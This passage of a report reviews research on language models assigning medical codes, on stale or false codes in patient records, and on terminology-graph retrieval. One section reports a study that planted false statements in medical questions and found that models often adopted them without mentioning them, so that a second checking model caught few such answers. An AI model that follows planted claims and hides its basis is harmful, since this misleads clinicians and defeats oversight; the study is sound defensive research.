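The main index leads from "fracture" through "radius" and "lower end" to S52.50. In the Tabular List, the coder adds a 1 for the right side and a seventh character, A, for active treatment of a closed fracture. The code is invalid without the seventh character. For a routine check while the bone heals, the seventh character would be D.

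The code for the fall, W01.0, has only four characters. Its ending must also be the seventh character, so the coder puts an X in the fifth and sixth places.

The coder has to know that an injury also needs codes for its cause and the place where it happened, find both details in the record, and search for each separately, because a search for "wrist fracture" will not return the place code for a kitchen.

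### What language models remember

The best-known test of language models on ICD codes measured how well they recall the codes. In December 2023, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues gave four model families the official descriptions of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and asked for the matching codes (*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, 2024). GPT-4, the best model, gave the exact code for 33.9 percent of the descriptions, and Google's Gemini Pro did so for 4.8 percent.

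Only 18.5 percent of GPT-4's wrong answers were fabricated codes. The rest were real codes with a different meaning, or categories too general for billing. Many were close to the correct code. *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, gives an example from the older ICD-9-CM. For "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate".

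GPT-4 did much better on common codes, which presumably appeared more often in its training data. When Soroush and colleagues sampled 200 codes in proportion to their use at the hospital, GPT-4 got 75.5 percent right.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have replaced the versions tested from all four families, and the test didn't let models look anything up, whereas current coding systems usually do. It also contained no clinical notes, so the models never had to decide which conditions should go on a bill.

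Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, can almost eliminate the memory problem. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on all 74,260 pairs of ICD-10-CM codes and descriptions. GPT-4o mini's share of exact answers rose from 3 to 97 percent. However, the test descriptions came from the training set, so the model was repeating what it had learned.

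After the same training, none of the three Llama models in the study got more than 0.01 percent right on real hospital notes. After a second round that covered misspellings, abbreviations and combined conditions, the first code given by the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was correct 69 percent of the time and in the right three-character category 87 percent of the time. Neither figure accounts for codes the model left out.

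Hou and colleagues examined 535 incorrect codes from 200 of these notes. For 42 percent, nothing in the note supported the code, such as a code for tobacco dependence when the note did not mention smoking. For another 38 percent, the note described symptoms but lacked the measurements needed for the diagnosis. Another 12 percent broke coding rules, for example by using the ordinary code for high blood pressure instead of the combined code in a patient with kidney disease. For the remaining 8 percent, the model misread the context, as when it coded a past cervical cancer as current.

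*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain for a much larger model, Llama 3-70B. Fine-tuning raised its F1 from 18 to 70 percent. Both the training and test charts were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on notes written by doctors. The researchers work for the companies Veradigm and Snowflake.

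A fine-tuned model also goes out of date as codes change. According to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, the October 2026 release added 190 codes and removed 30, for a total of 74,879.

### An agent with a coder's reference books

Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, gave language models the same reference works that human coders use. Each model acted as an agent, which means that it chose its own next step and could return to any tool as often as it needed. The nine tools were:

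- searches of the Alphabetic Index, the drug table, the tumor table and the index of external causes (four tools)
- a browser that lists the more specific codes under a general one
- a lookup of a code's full entry in the Tabular List
- a lookup of sections of the official guidelines
- a source of suggestions from PLM-ICD, an older neural network, which the researchers switched on only in a separate experiment
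- a submission tool for the final codes.

The submission tool rejected any code that had not appeared in an earlier search or browsing result, so a model could not submit a fabricated code from memory.

The first test set was 150 discharge summaries from one hospital, whose coders had assigned about 15 codes to each. Yock and colleagues classed a code as rare if it occurred up to 100 times in the records used to train PLM-ICD, uncommon if it occurred 101 to 1,000 times, and common if it occurred more often than that. A second set of 153 summaries tested only the codes for injuries, poisonings and their external causes.

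The agent was compared with two other systems, PLM-ICD and CodeSeeker. PLM-ICD scores every code it was trained to predict and returns those above a threshold, without looking anything up. CodeSeeker uses a language model and official coding resources but always follows the same four steps: analyze, locate, assign and verify. The table gives F1 in percent.

| System | All codes: rare | All codes: uncommon | All codes: common | Injury and cause: rare | Injury and cause: uncommon | Injury and cause: common |
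|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no tools | 18 | 29 | 50 | 14 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent with tools | 35 | 43 | 58 | 28 | 36 | 28 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 48 | 61 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| PLM-ICD | 23 | 47 | 66 | 26 | 38 | 44 |

On rare codes overall, the tools mainly helped Claude Opus 4.6 submit fewer wrong codes. Its precision rose from 13 to 32 percent, while recall rose only from 32 to 40 percent. On common injury and external-cause codes, the gain was in recall, which rose from 3 to 24 percent. Without tools, the model hardly ever produced the codes for cause and place.

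Yock and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models, Qwen 3.5 Plus and GLM-5 Turbo. Both models' F1 on rare codes also about doubled with the tools, but Qwen did slightly worse with them on common codes. Lookup therefore helps most with the codes a model recalls least reliably.

CodeSeeker was the best system on rare codes overall but failed almost completely on injuries. Yock and colleagues attribute this to its fixed order of steps, which prevents it from going back to search for the cause and place of an injury it has found. That is probably only part of the explanation, because CodeSeeker also missed nearly all the codes for the injuries themselves.

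The agent also had an explicit instruction to add external-cause codes after any injury. When the researchers removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same, but GPT-5.2's F1 on common injury and external-cause codes fell from 32 to 9 percent. The margins of error were wide, but the results suggest that some models need to be told a rule even when they can look it up.

PLM-ICD did about as well as the agent on rare and uncommon injury codes and better on common ones. It had been trained on the same hospital's past coding, so it could learn which codes usually appear together there. When the agents were given its suggestions, GPT-5.2 improved on rare codes, but Claude Opus 4.6 got worse because it searched the index less and focused on checking the suggestions.

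### Missed codes and unnecessary codes

Yock and colleagues traced the missed injury and external-cause codes to the step where the agents lost them. Most had never appeared in any search or browsing result: 66 percent of the missed injury codes, 83 percent of the missed place codes and 86 percent of the missed codes for how the injury happened. Wrong seventh characters explained at most 3 percent of the misses. In the wrist example, the agent would most likely fail by never searching for the code for the kitchen.

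The unnecessary codes came from a later step. Depending on the model, only 36 to 56 percent of the submitted codes matched those of the hospital's coders. The rest were false positives, and 74 to 95 percent of these were real codes that the agent had found and verified in the Tabular List. The gate could not stop them because it checks only whether a search has returned the code, not whether the patient's record justifies billing it.

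In one test case, the patient had abdominal pain and a discharge diagnosis of "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the rule on uncertain diagnoses and correctly coded both diseases. It also coded the patient's sleep apnea, which the note listed under past medical history. The hospital's coders had left sleep apnea out, so the extra code counted as an error, although Yock and colleagues call the model's choice defensible.

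Some of the false positives are therefore disagreements between reasonable coders. The answer key also has mistakes, including codes for conditions that don't appear in the notes. Both problems make the agents look less accurate than they are, though the study does not estimate by how much.

A final check against the note can remove many wrong codes. In *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a search first collected about 467 candidate codes per note, including 73 percent of the correct ones. A ranking program cut the list to about 50, and GPT-4o then compared these with the note and kept about 10. Without GPT-4o's check, precision fell from 48 to 11 percent, while recall rose from 53 to 62 percent. The check was worth the lost recall, but about half of the final codes were still wrong.

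### What average scores conceal

KREL also receives coding rules, such as which code must accompany another. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules, F1 fell from 51 to 49 percent. Only 30 of the 541 codes in the answer key depended on the rules, so an average over all codes barely reflects whether a system can follow them. KREL found 20 of those 30 codes, whereas two systems without its rule graph found 6 and 3.

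Routine cases can inflate an average even more. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (Malycha, White and colleagues, 2026) describes CODEXA, a program that suggests codes to hospital coders in Adelaide. It uses an older type of language model that selects codes and does not write text. Its F1 was 71 percent on 50,000 hospital episodes that it had not trained on.

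A second calculation excluded more than a third of those episodes, mostly routine kidney dialysis sessions, which are so alike that CODEXA scored over 99 percent in the dialysis units. On the remaining roughly 32,000 episodes, its F1 was 58 percent, and it identified the exact main diagnosis in 52 percent. In psychiatry and in the care of patients with several complex illnesses, F1 was between 24 and 47 percent. The 71 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how CODEXA would perform in a psychiatric hospital.

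All of these figures come from Malycha and colleagues, all but one of whom own shares in the company that helped develop the program. In September 2026, coders were still validating CODEXA and not yet using it in routine work.

Averages dominated by common codes also hide poor performance on rare ones. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies. In those that reported both kinds of average, F1 was consistently lower when each code counted equally than when each use of a code counted equally.

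### A trial in a Taiwanese hospital

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM...*, tested coding models in the daily work of a hospital in Kaohsiung. They fine-tuned BioMistral, a medical language model, on the hospital's discharge summaries. The best version reached an F1 of 78 percent on records from the trial period. It scored 64 percent without retraining at a second Taiwanese hospital, where doctors organized their summaries differently.

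The trial lasted 13 weeks. Ten certified coders rotated weekly between coding by hand and coding with suggestions from one of three models, and they coded 10,688 usable records. They were faster with all three models than by hand, and Dai and colleagues report that accuracy did not decline. An eleventh coder refused to use the AI interface and left the trial.

The time saved depended little on the quality of the suggestions. Coders saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, whose F1 on the trial records was 53 percent, compared with at least 75 percent for BioMistral. Even an older neural network with an F1 of 22 percent made them faster. A hospital therefore can't infer from faster coding that the suggested codes are good, and has to audit the codes its staff submit.

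### Billing codes and clinical decisions

A set of codes can be correct for billing but misleading about the patient's condition. In the abdominal pain case, the correct set included both colitis and appendicitis because the doctors could not decide between them. Software that later read only the codes would treat both diseases as confirmed. It would also miss the patient's sleep apnea, which an anesthetist would want to know about before the next operation.

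F1 weights every code equally, so leaving out Y92.010, which records that the injury happened in a kitchen, counts as much as leaving out the fracture. Clinicians don't need to know the location to set the bone, so the low scores on injuries and their causes probably exaggerate the clinical danger. But coding a past cancer as a current one also counts as a single error, and it could distort every later recommendation that relies on the record.

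Most coding also takes place after discharge, too late to affect decisions during that stay. The codes can affect care only later, when another program or clinician treats them as a medical history. None of these coding studies measured that effect. Before using such codes for decision support, a hospital would need to compare them with the conditions its patients actually have, because agreement with its billing coders doesn't establish that the codes are clinically accurate.

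## Outdated codes and errors in the patient's coded record

A language model can summarize a patient's codes accurately and still mislead the doctor, because the codes may be wrong. Some were right when a clinician entered them, but the terminology has since changed. Others name a disease the patient never had. Connecting the model to a terminology server solves neither problem. The server can confirm that I21.9 means an acute heart attack, but not that the patient had one.

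### How terminologies change

ICD-10-CM has a new release every October and sometimes a smaller one in April. Many additions are narrow. Of the 190 codes new in October 2026, 33 concern pregnancies that continue after the early loss of a twin, according to *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists. Other changes affect everyday diagnoses. Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026) warned that three codes would replace the one for the most common cause of heel pain, and that doctors would have to specify a side. If an old record doesn't mention the side, software can't choose between left and right when it updates the code.

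An update can also change the notes that define a code without changing its number. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Tabular List of Diseases and Injuries 2022 Addenda April Update* removed the words "right leg" from the inclusion note for I70.32, a code for diseased limb bypass grafts that cause pain at rest. A program that compared only the code numbers before and after the update would miss this change.

SNOMED CT changes monthly. When SNOMED International retires a concept, it marks it inactive but keeps its number in the release files so that old records remain readable. The files often link the retired concept to a replacement. An ambiguous concept may have several possible replacements, and only the patient's notes can show which one fits.

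A retired concept also loses its place in the hierarchy. A program that finds patients with any kind of ischemic heart disease by following current "is a" relationships will miss a patient whose only relevant code is retired, unless its developers also made it follow the links from retired concepts. Language models add to the problem because they produce retired codes when they generate codes without looking them up, as the entity-linking tests showed.

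Each country updates its national extension of SNOMED CT on its own schedule, and a diagnosis coded in one country's extension can also be lost in another country. If a British hospital's server lacks the US extension and the software skips codes it doesn't recognize, it will miss an American visitor's persistent asthma and won't warn a doctor who prescribes propranolol that the drug is dangerous for people with asthma.

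### Detail lost in maps to ICD

Official maps from SNOMED CT to ICD are many-to-one. Myocardial necrosis, for example, gets the same ICD code as a heart attack, I21.9. Suppose a drug has damaged a patient's heart muscle, and the doctor correctly records myocardial necrosis. The hospital's software applies the map correctly and sends only the ICD code to another hospital, where a language model correctly interprets I21.9 and reports a heart attack the patient did not have. The first hospital could prevent the error by sending the SNOMED CT code or the doctor's own words along with the ICD code.

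### Low back pain before and after October 2021

Whether a code is right can depend on the date. Until September 30, 2021, American clinicians billed low back pain as M54.5. AAPM&R's *Low Back Pain Diagnosis Coding Update* (2022), from the US academy of rehabilitation physicians, lists the three codes that replaced it the next day:

| Code | Meaning | US visit in September 2021 | US visit since October 2021 |
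|---|---|---|---|
| M54.5 | Low back pain | Valid | Not valid for billing |
| M54.50 | Low back pain, unspecified | Did not exist | Valid |
| M54.51 | Vertebrogenic low back pain, which arises in the vertebrae | Did not exist | Valid |
| M54.59 | Other low back pain | Did not exist | Valid |

The physical therapists' association APTA (2021) told its members to use the new codes for visits and discharges from October 1. The correct code therefore depends on when the patient received care rather than when the hospital sends the bill. CMS applies the same rule to the October 2026 update. The correct code also depends on the country, since M54.5 is still the code for low back pain in WHO's version of ICD-10.

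A test that ignores which release of a code set applies can mark a correct answer as wrong. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the official 2025 descriptions of randomly chosen ICD-10-CM codes and asked for the codes. The model's F1 was 44 percent. They attribute much of the loss to "close-but-wrong" codes, such as M54.50 where the answer key had M54.5. But for an American visit in 2025, M54.50 is a valid code and M54.5 is not.

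Cohen and colleagues do not explain how M54.5 got into the key. It may have come from an older list, or from one that included the general headings above the billable codes. They also do not report how many of the other errors had the same cause, so the model may have done somewhat better than 44 percent. Conversely, a model that has memorized old codes will score well against an old answer key and then produce bills that insurers reject.

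Release changes also affect how a model reads a patient's history. For example, the record of an American patient who has had back pain since 2018 might contain M54.5 until September 2021 and M54.50 after that. If the software retrieves only M54.50, a model asked when the pain began will answer late 2021. Filtering out codes missing from the current release causes the same error, because it deletes three years of history. A safer filter would check each code against the release in force on the date of the visit.

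### Alerts that stopped without warning

Conventional decision support has had this problem for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for patients on amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

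The rule identified amiodarone by 40, an internal code in the hospital's record system. In November 2009 that code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Alerts continued for patients already on the drug because their records kept the old code, but the rule did not recognize the new code in the records of patients who started amiodarone later.

The failure had no visible effect for the first year, because new patients would not yet have triggered the alert. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it. No error message appeared, and a doctor who saw no alert had no reason to suspect a fault.

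One of the researchers discovered the failure by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the software on test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. To estimate how many alerts were missed, Wright and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the alert counts from before and after the failure, which predicted 33,293 alerts for the affected period. The software had produced 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing, or 29 percent. The number of patients affected was smaller, since one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

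The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found another silent failure. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days after someone apparently edited the wrong rule. A hospital can use the same method to watch for a sudden drop in how often a language model mentions a particular drug or test, though a slow decline like the one in the amiodarone alerts is easier to miss.

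A faulty lookup service can also cause unnecessary alerts. Another alert at the hospital suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on an external service to classify drugs. After a server restart, a database fault made the service report that no drugs belonged to the relevant classes. The software therefore treated every patient with coronary artery disease as untreated and produced about 69,600 unnecessary alerts in 19 days. Users complained almost at once. A language model connected to a terminology server shouldn't treat an empty reply as evidence about the patient, because the server may be broken.

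*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes 68 cases from 14 American sites. The most common causes were mistakes in designing or building a rule, followed by new codes that nobody had added to the rules. In one case, a medical center had an alert for patients who needed regular blood tests while taking the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. When a new brand, Equetro, was launched, staff added it to the drug list but not to the rule, so doctors got no reminders for patients taking it. Code changes also caused false alerts. If a laboratory gives a test a new code, reminders for that test may keep appearing after the patient has had it.

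A language model can read the word "amiodarone" in a medication list without relying on the drug's code, whether 40 or 7099. But software often uses codes to select which parts of a long record go into the prompt. If it uses an outdated code, the drug is left out of the prompt, and the model may write a convincing medication review that omits it. All the cases that Wright and colleagues describe involved rule-based software, so they don't show how often this happens with language models.

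### Heart attack codes for patients without heart attacks

A valid, current code can still be wrong about the patient. In *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. They compared the ICD codes from 619,599 adult emergency visits over ten years with the diagnoses the treating doctors documented.

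The researchers report 1,647 false positives (a code without the diagnosis) and 257 false negatives (the diagnosis without a code). Working back from their percentages gives about 4,325 correct codes:

| | Doctors documented the syndrome | Doctors did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | about 4,325 | 1,647 | about 5,972 |
| Code absent | 257 | about 613,370 | about 613,627 |

Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is the share of patients with the diagnosis who also had the code:

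4,325 ÷ (4,325 + 257) = 94.4 percent

Positive predictive value, the medical term for precision, is the share of patients with the code who also had the diagnosis:

4,325 ÷ (4,325 + 1,647) = 72.4 percent

Specificity, the share of patients without the diagnosis who also had no code for it, was 99.7 percent. More than a quarter of the patients with the code still did not have the diagnosis. High specificity does little to show that a recorded code is correct, because almost everyone who visits an emergency department has some other problem, and even a low error rate among so many patients can produce a large share of the codes.

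These measures are easy to confuse. *Validation of Acute Coronary Syndrome International Classification of Diseases Codes* (2026), a conference abstract on an earlier analysis of Stanford's emergency visits, concludes that 3 in 1,000 visits coded as acute coronary syndrome were not acute coronary syndrome. The correct number is 287 in 1,000, based on the abstract's own predictive value of 71.3 percent. The 3 in 1,000 figure is the share of all emergency visits that had a false code.

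In 80.3 percent of the false positives, or about 1,320 visits, doctors had suspected the syndrome and later ruled it out. Out of every 100 patients with the code, about 72 had the diagnosis, 22 had been cleared of it, and the rest had the code for other reasons.

The patient with "r/o MI" in the invented emergency note could easily become one of the 22. Suppose a member of staff enters I21.9 when ordering the tests. The tests show no heart attack, and the patient goes home. Under the official coding rules the visit should be coded as chest pain, but nobody removes I21.9. A year later, a language model summarizes the record for another doctor and lists a previous heart attack. A program that checks the summary against the codes will find the statement supported. The doctor may then prescribe aspirin to prevent another heart attack, although the patient never had one and already takes warfarin,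 so adding aspirin raises the risk of bleeding. To catch the error, the software would have to check the test results or the discharge note as well as the code.

The study probably overestimates how many cases the codes capture. In the earlier analysis, the researchers looked for missed cases only among patients who had both a code for coronary artery disease and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Unstable angina doesn't raise troponin, so this search would have missed uncoded cases of it. Also, the reference standard was the doctors' own diagnoses, which can be wrong.

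Amponsah and colleagues nevertheless consider the codes suitable for training a screening model, and they are probably right. The earlier abstract explains that the model is meant to identify patients who need an early electrocardiogram, a quick and painless recording of the heart's electrical activity. Patients whose doctors suspected a heart attack needed one even if the suspicion proved wrong. Including them in the training data may lead to some unnecessary recordings, but these do far less harm than a missed heart attack. The same false code is more dangerous in a medical history, where it can influence treatment for years.

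Other comparisons give much worse results for heart attacks. *ICD codes are insufficient to create datasets* uses All of Us, a large American research database in which 14,875 people had a heart attack code and 23,598 had laboratory results that indicated a heart attack. Only 6,531 people were in both groups, so just 44 percent of those with a code had laboratory confirmation. The other 56 percent didn't necessarily have false codes, since some may have had their blood tests at a hospital that didn't share its results. Blood markers of heart damage can also rise for reasons other than a heart attack.

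Codes are more reliable for some other diseases. Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, studied eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. In a test group of 100 patients, 97 percent of those with the code had the disease, though the code missed 14 percent of cases. Precision was probably high partly because doctors usually diagnose this disease from a biopsy, so they have less reason to enter the code on suspicion alone.

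Ketchem and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo read the patients' clinic notes and biopsy reports. On its own, the model missed a quarter of the cases, more than the codes did. When a patient was counted as a case if either the code or the model indicated the disease, the misses fell to 8 percent without lowering precision. With only 36 true cases, though, the improvement could have been due to chance. This method can add diagnoses that coders left out, but it can't remove a false one, because a code alone is enough to count the patient as a case.

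### False statements planted in medical questions

A model that doesn't accept every entry in the record as true might detect one that doesn't fit the rest of the case. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested how well models resist false information by adding one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. In one version, the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a particular wrong answer. In another, it asserted that this answer was correct without giving a reason.

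| Model | Chose the planted answer after an invented claim | Chose it after a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The stronger models were misled less often, but the bare assertion still misled GPT-5.4 about half the time. When Linzmayer and Elhadad gave the models a true hint instead, all three chose the correct answer more than 88 percent of the time. Without a hint, the smallest model was correct only 47 percent of the time. Teaching a model to discount everything it is given would therefore lose much of the benefit of grounding.

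On a subset of 1,153 questions, 87 percent of GPT-5.4's final answers did not mention the bare assertion, and 61 percent of those answers had adopted the wrong option. A second model that checked the final text for misled answers detected at most 32 percent of them. It detected as many as 78 percent when it could also read an open model's intermediate reasoning and had instructions on what to look for. Companies such as OpenAI don't release the full reasoning of their leading models, so a hospital that uses one can't apply the more effective check.

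These were exam questions with an artificial sentence at the end, so the percentages don't carry over directly to patient records. False information in a real record can also look more convincing. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that doctors may copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it reads like established history. In another experiment, researchers inserted a single false recommendation into real discharge notes. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes one of them, Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, as saying that a claim's wording affects the models more than whether it is correct.

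The effect of a statement also depends on its apparent source. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often when the bare assertion seemed to come from a medical authority, 53 points more when it had no particular source, and only 4 points more when it seemed to come from the patient. A diagnosis code resembles a bare assertion from a medical authority, since it names a disease without giving reasons and comes from a hospital. If models also discount true statements from patients, a patient who says "I never had a heart attack" may struggle to correct a false I21.9 code.

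## Fetching terminology relations and passing them to the model

Once software has linked a patient's conditions to codes, it can follow the terminology's relations from those codes to further facts and give these to a language model. It has to select which facts to pass on because the terminologies are so large. The May 2024 International Edition of SNOMED CT has 367,584 concepts and 1,215,543 relationships (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *MedCT*), and UMLS is about ten times larger. An accurate terminology doesn't help if the software leaves out the relevant facts.

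### A two-step path from the emergency note

In the invented emergency note, entity linking matches "MI" to the SNOMED CT concept for myocardial infarction. Two relations lead on from there:

> Myocardial infarction → *associated morphology* → Infarct → *is a* → Necrosis

The first relation comes from Find-A-Code's *22298006 myocardial infarction* and the second from TermHub's *55641003 Infarct*. An infarct is tissue that has died because its blood supply failed, and necrosis is the general term for tissue death. Software stores each relation as a triple: a concept, a named relation and another concept.

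The path is correct but of little use to the doctor. Current language models can already state that a heart attack kills heart muscle, and the path contains nothing about warfarin. It also starts from a disease that the doctor only suspects, because the linker dropped "r/o" (rule out).

### Following relations for K steps

Developers choose how many steps, K, the software follows from each starting concept. If every concept had b neighbors, K steps would reach at most

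b + b² + … + b^K

concepts. With ten neighbors each, two steps reach up to 110 concepts and five steps up to 111,110. In practice the number of neighbors varies enormously. Gao, Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Models and Medical Knowledge Grounding for Diagnosis Prediction*, found between 2 and 33,000 concepts within one step in UMLS, with a median of 368. General concepts make the graph grow especially fast. A third step from "Necrosis", for example, can lead to dead tissue in any organ.

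Zeng and colleagues measured this growth on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. Two steps through the full UMLS produced graphs of thousands of concepts, and five steps produced graphs of more than a million, over a quarter of all concepts in UMLS. Most systems stop at two steps, a convention from earlier work on graphs of everyday knowledge, which have far fewer connections.

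The size also depends on which concepts the software tries to connect. For a multiple-choice question, it can look for paths between any two linked concepts, or only for paths from the question to an answer option. If one option were "old myocardial infarction", "myocardium structure" would connect it to the note, because Find-A-Code's *1755008 old myocardial infarction* lists the same finding site for it as for myocardial infarction.

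Zeng and colleagues compared the two rules on MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. At two steps, connecting all the linked concepts produced graphs averaging 46,871 concepts, whereas keeping only question-to-answer paths produced graphs averaging 537. Most of each larger graph therefore doesn't bear directly on the choice between the answers. However, the smaller graphs omit an answer option entirely if the linker finds no concept in that option.

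### How DR.KNOWS chooses its paths

*Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, a complete system of this kind that suggests diagnoses from doctors' daily hospital notes. A physician first reduced the 270 relation types in UMLS to the 107 most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of". The system links expressions in the note to UMLS concepts, fetches every concept one step away, and scores the resulting paths against the note. It then takes a second step only from the best-scoring concepts.

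To score the paths, DR.KNOWS uses a graph neural network, which updates each concept's embedding with those of its neighbors:

new h(v) = MLP[(1 + ε) × h(v) + sum of h(u) over all neighbors u]

Here h(v) is the current embedding of concept v, and ε is a learned number that sets the weight of the concept's own embedding relative to its neighbors'. MLP is a small neural network. After one round, the embedding of "myocardial infarction" reflects "infarct", and after two rounds it also reflects "necrosis". Another part of the system compares each path with the note and selects which paths to include in the language model's prompt.

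The selection was often wrong. On notes from intensive care, the best version found 37 percent of the diagnoses, and only 19 percent of the concepts it returned were correct. The test counted only diagnoses that the graph linked to a concept in the note within two steps, so missing any others did not lower the score.

Even so, the paths improved the automatic scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. With five worked examples in the prompt, its F1 score for diagnoses rose from 21 to 26 percent. Two medical professionals compared its answers for 92 notes with and without the paths and found no overall difference in quality. They strongly agreed with its reasoning in 55 percent of answers with the paths and 50 percent without. Its reasoning also left out needed support more often with the paths (16 percent against 10 percent), though this difference could be due to chance.

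One retrieved path led from "drug allergy" to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine, although the patient's note read "no known drug allergies". The relation exists in the terminology but didn't apply to this patient. In the same case, the system also retrieved a path to the correct diagnosis, cirrhosis of the liver, but ChatGPT left it out of its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now obsolete, and current models may use such paths better, but they can't recover a fact that the path selector discarded.

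### What pruning has to keep

Pruning cuts an expanded graph down to a size the model can process. Three systems from 2021 and 2022, QA-GNN, GreaseLM and DRAGON, keep at most 200 concepts for each pair of question and answer option. QA-GNN and GreaseLM use a language model to score how well each concept's name fits the text of the question and answer. DRAGON compares word embeddings instead.

Zeng and colleagues examined the data these systems had prepared for MedQA. The graphs averaged about 298 concepts before pruning, and 70 to 73 percent exceeded the limit. After pruning, only about 1.5 concepts from the answer option remained. A limit of 200 would discard over 99 percent of each of the graphs with 46,871 concepts.

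An experiment outside medicine suggests that losing the facts that lead to the answer does more harm than losing other facts. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six language models 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge, with 50 triples in each prompt. Replacing up to about half of the triples with unrelated facts, while keeping the path to the answer, changed F1 by only 0.3 percentage points. Replacing all of them with facts about something else lowered F1 from 63 to 23 percent.

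This suggests that pruning should above all keep the path to the answer, even if some irrelevant material stays in. It doesn't show that false material is harmless. *GraphMed-LT* (2025), which describes a medical dialogue system, reports that corrupted relations reduced the system's accuracy most and irrelevant retrieved triples reduced it least. The system keeps facts about the patient separate from retrieved background knowledge, which probably limits the harm from irrelevant triples.

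### Three ways to pass the relations on

**Writing the relations into the prompt** works with any language model. In Canedo's experiment, the order of the triples made no measurable difference. The format mattered mainly for questions that needed a single triple, where results depended on whether the format spelled out the relation's name. Software should therefore write "finding site" rather than the relation's code number.

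A model can misinterpret a relation even when its name is readable. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that a language model used to extract medical triples from text misinterpreted UMLS relations and substituted its own meanings, and that including several examples in the prompt did not reliably correct this. Most systems that put UMLS content in the prompt also leave out the definitions and semantic types that could clarify what a concept is.

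A separate graph neural network can encode the terminology relations. QA-GNN combines this network's output with the language model's, while GreaseLM exchanges information between the two networks at several of the language model's layers. For a multiple-choice question, the combined system scores each option and picks the highest. The graph network preserves the connections between concepts better than a list of sentences does. But combining the two networks requires access to the language model's inner layers, which hospitals don't have when they use a model through a company's online service.

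Of the 21 systems whose method Zeng and colleagues could classify, seven use terminology relations only to train the model, so no one can inspect which relations contributed to a particular answer.

### Twenty-five studies of "UMLS"

In their October 2026 review, Zeng and colleagues asked whether the gains reported for UMLS come from UMLS itself. They collected 25 studies from 2020 to 2025 that used it for medical question answering or similar reasoning tasks. Twenty-one of the studies (84 percent) do not report which UMLS release they used. The other four each used a different release, ranging in size from about 3.4 to 4.7 million concepts.

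The studies also used very different parts of UMLS. Almost all took only names and relations, which fill two of the 23 tables in the Metathesaurus. One study kept only four relation types, and no two studies that reported their filters used the same filters. QA-GNN's graph has about 9,000 concepts, while another study's has 2.53 million. Two papers that report results "with UMLS" may therefore have given their models almost entirely different knowledge.

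Readers often cannot reconstruct a study's linking, its expansion or how it passed the relations to the model. Only 11 of the 25 studies published their code, and only six of those allowed all three to be reconstructed.

### Losses before the relations reach the model

To measure the effect of these choices, Zeng and colleagues first compared the linking program scispaCy, used by ten of the 17 systems with an identifiable linker, with the older MetaMap. On MedQA questions, which average 116.6 words, MetaMap found twice as many concepts as scispaCy, an average of 116.5 per question, or nearly one per word.

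Many of these links were wrong or too general to be useful. The researchers checked all the links for 40 answer options by hand and judged 36 percent of MetaMap's and 47 percent of scispaCy's to be correct. But MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, and scispaCy for only 36. A developer therefore has to choose between a linker that adds more unusable links and one that sometimes finds no correct concept for an answer option.

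They then kept scispaCy's method of finding expressions fixed and changed only the UMLS content it could link to. The table gives the average number of concepts found per MedQA question.

| UMLS content | In the question | In the four answer options |
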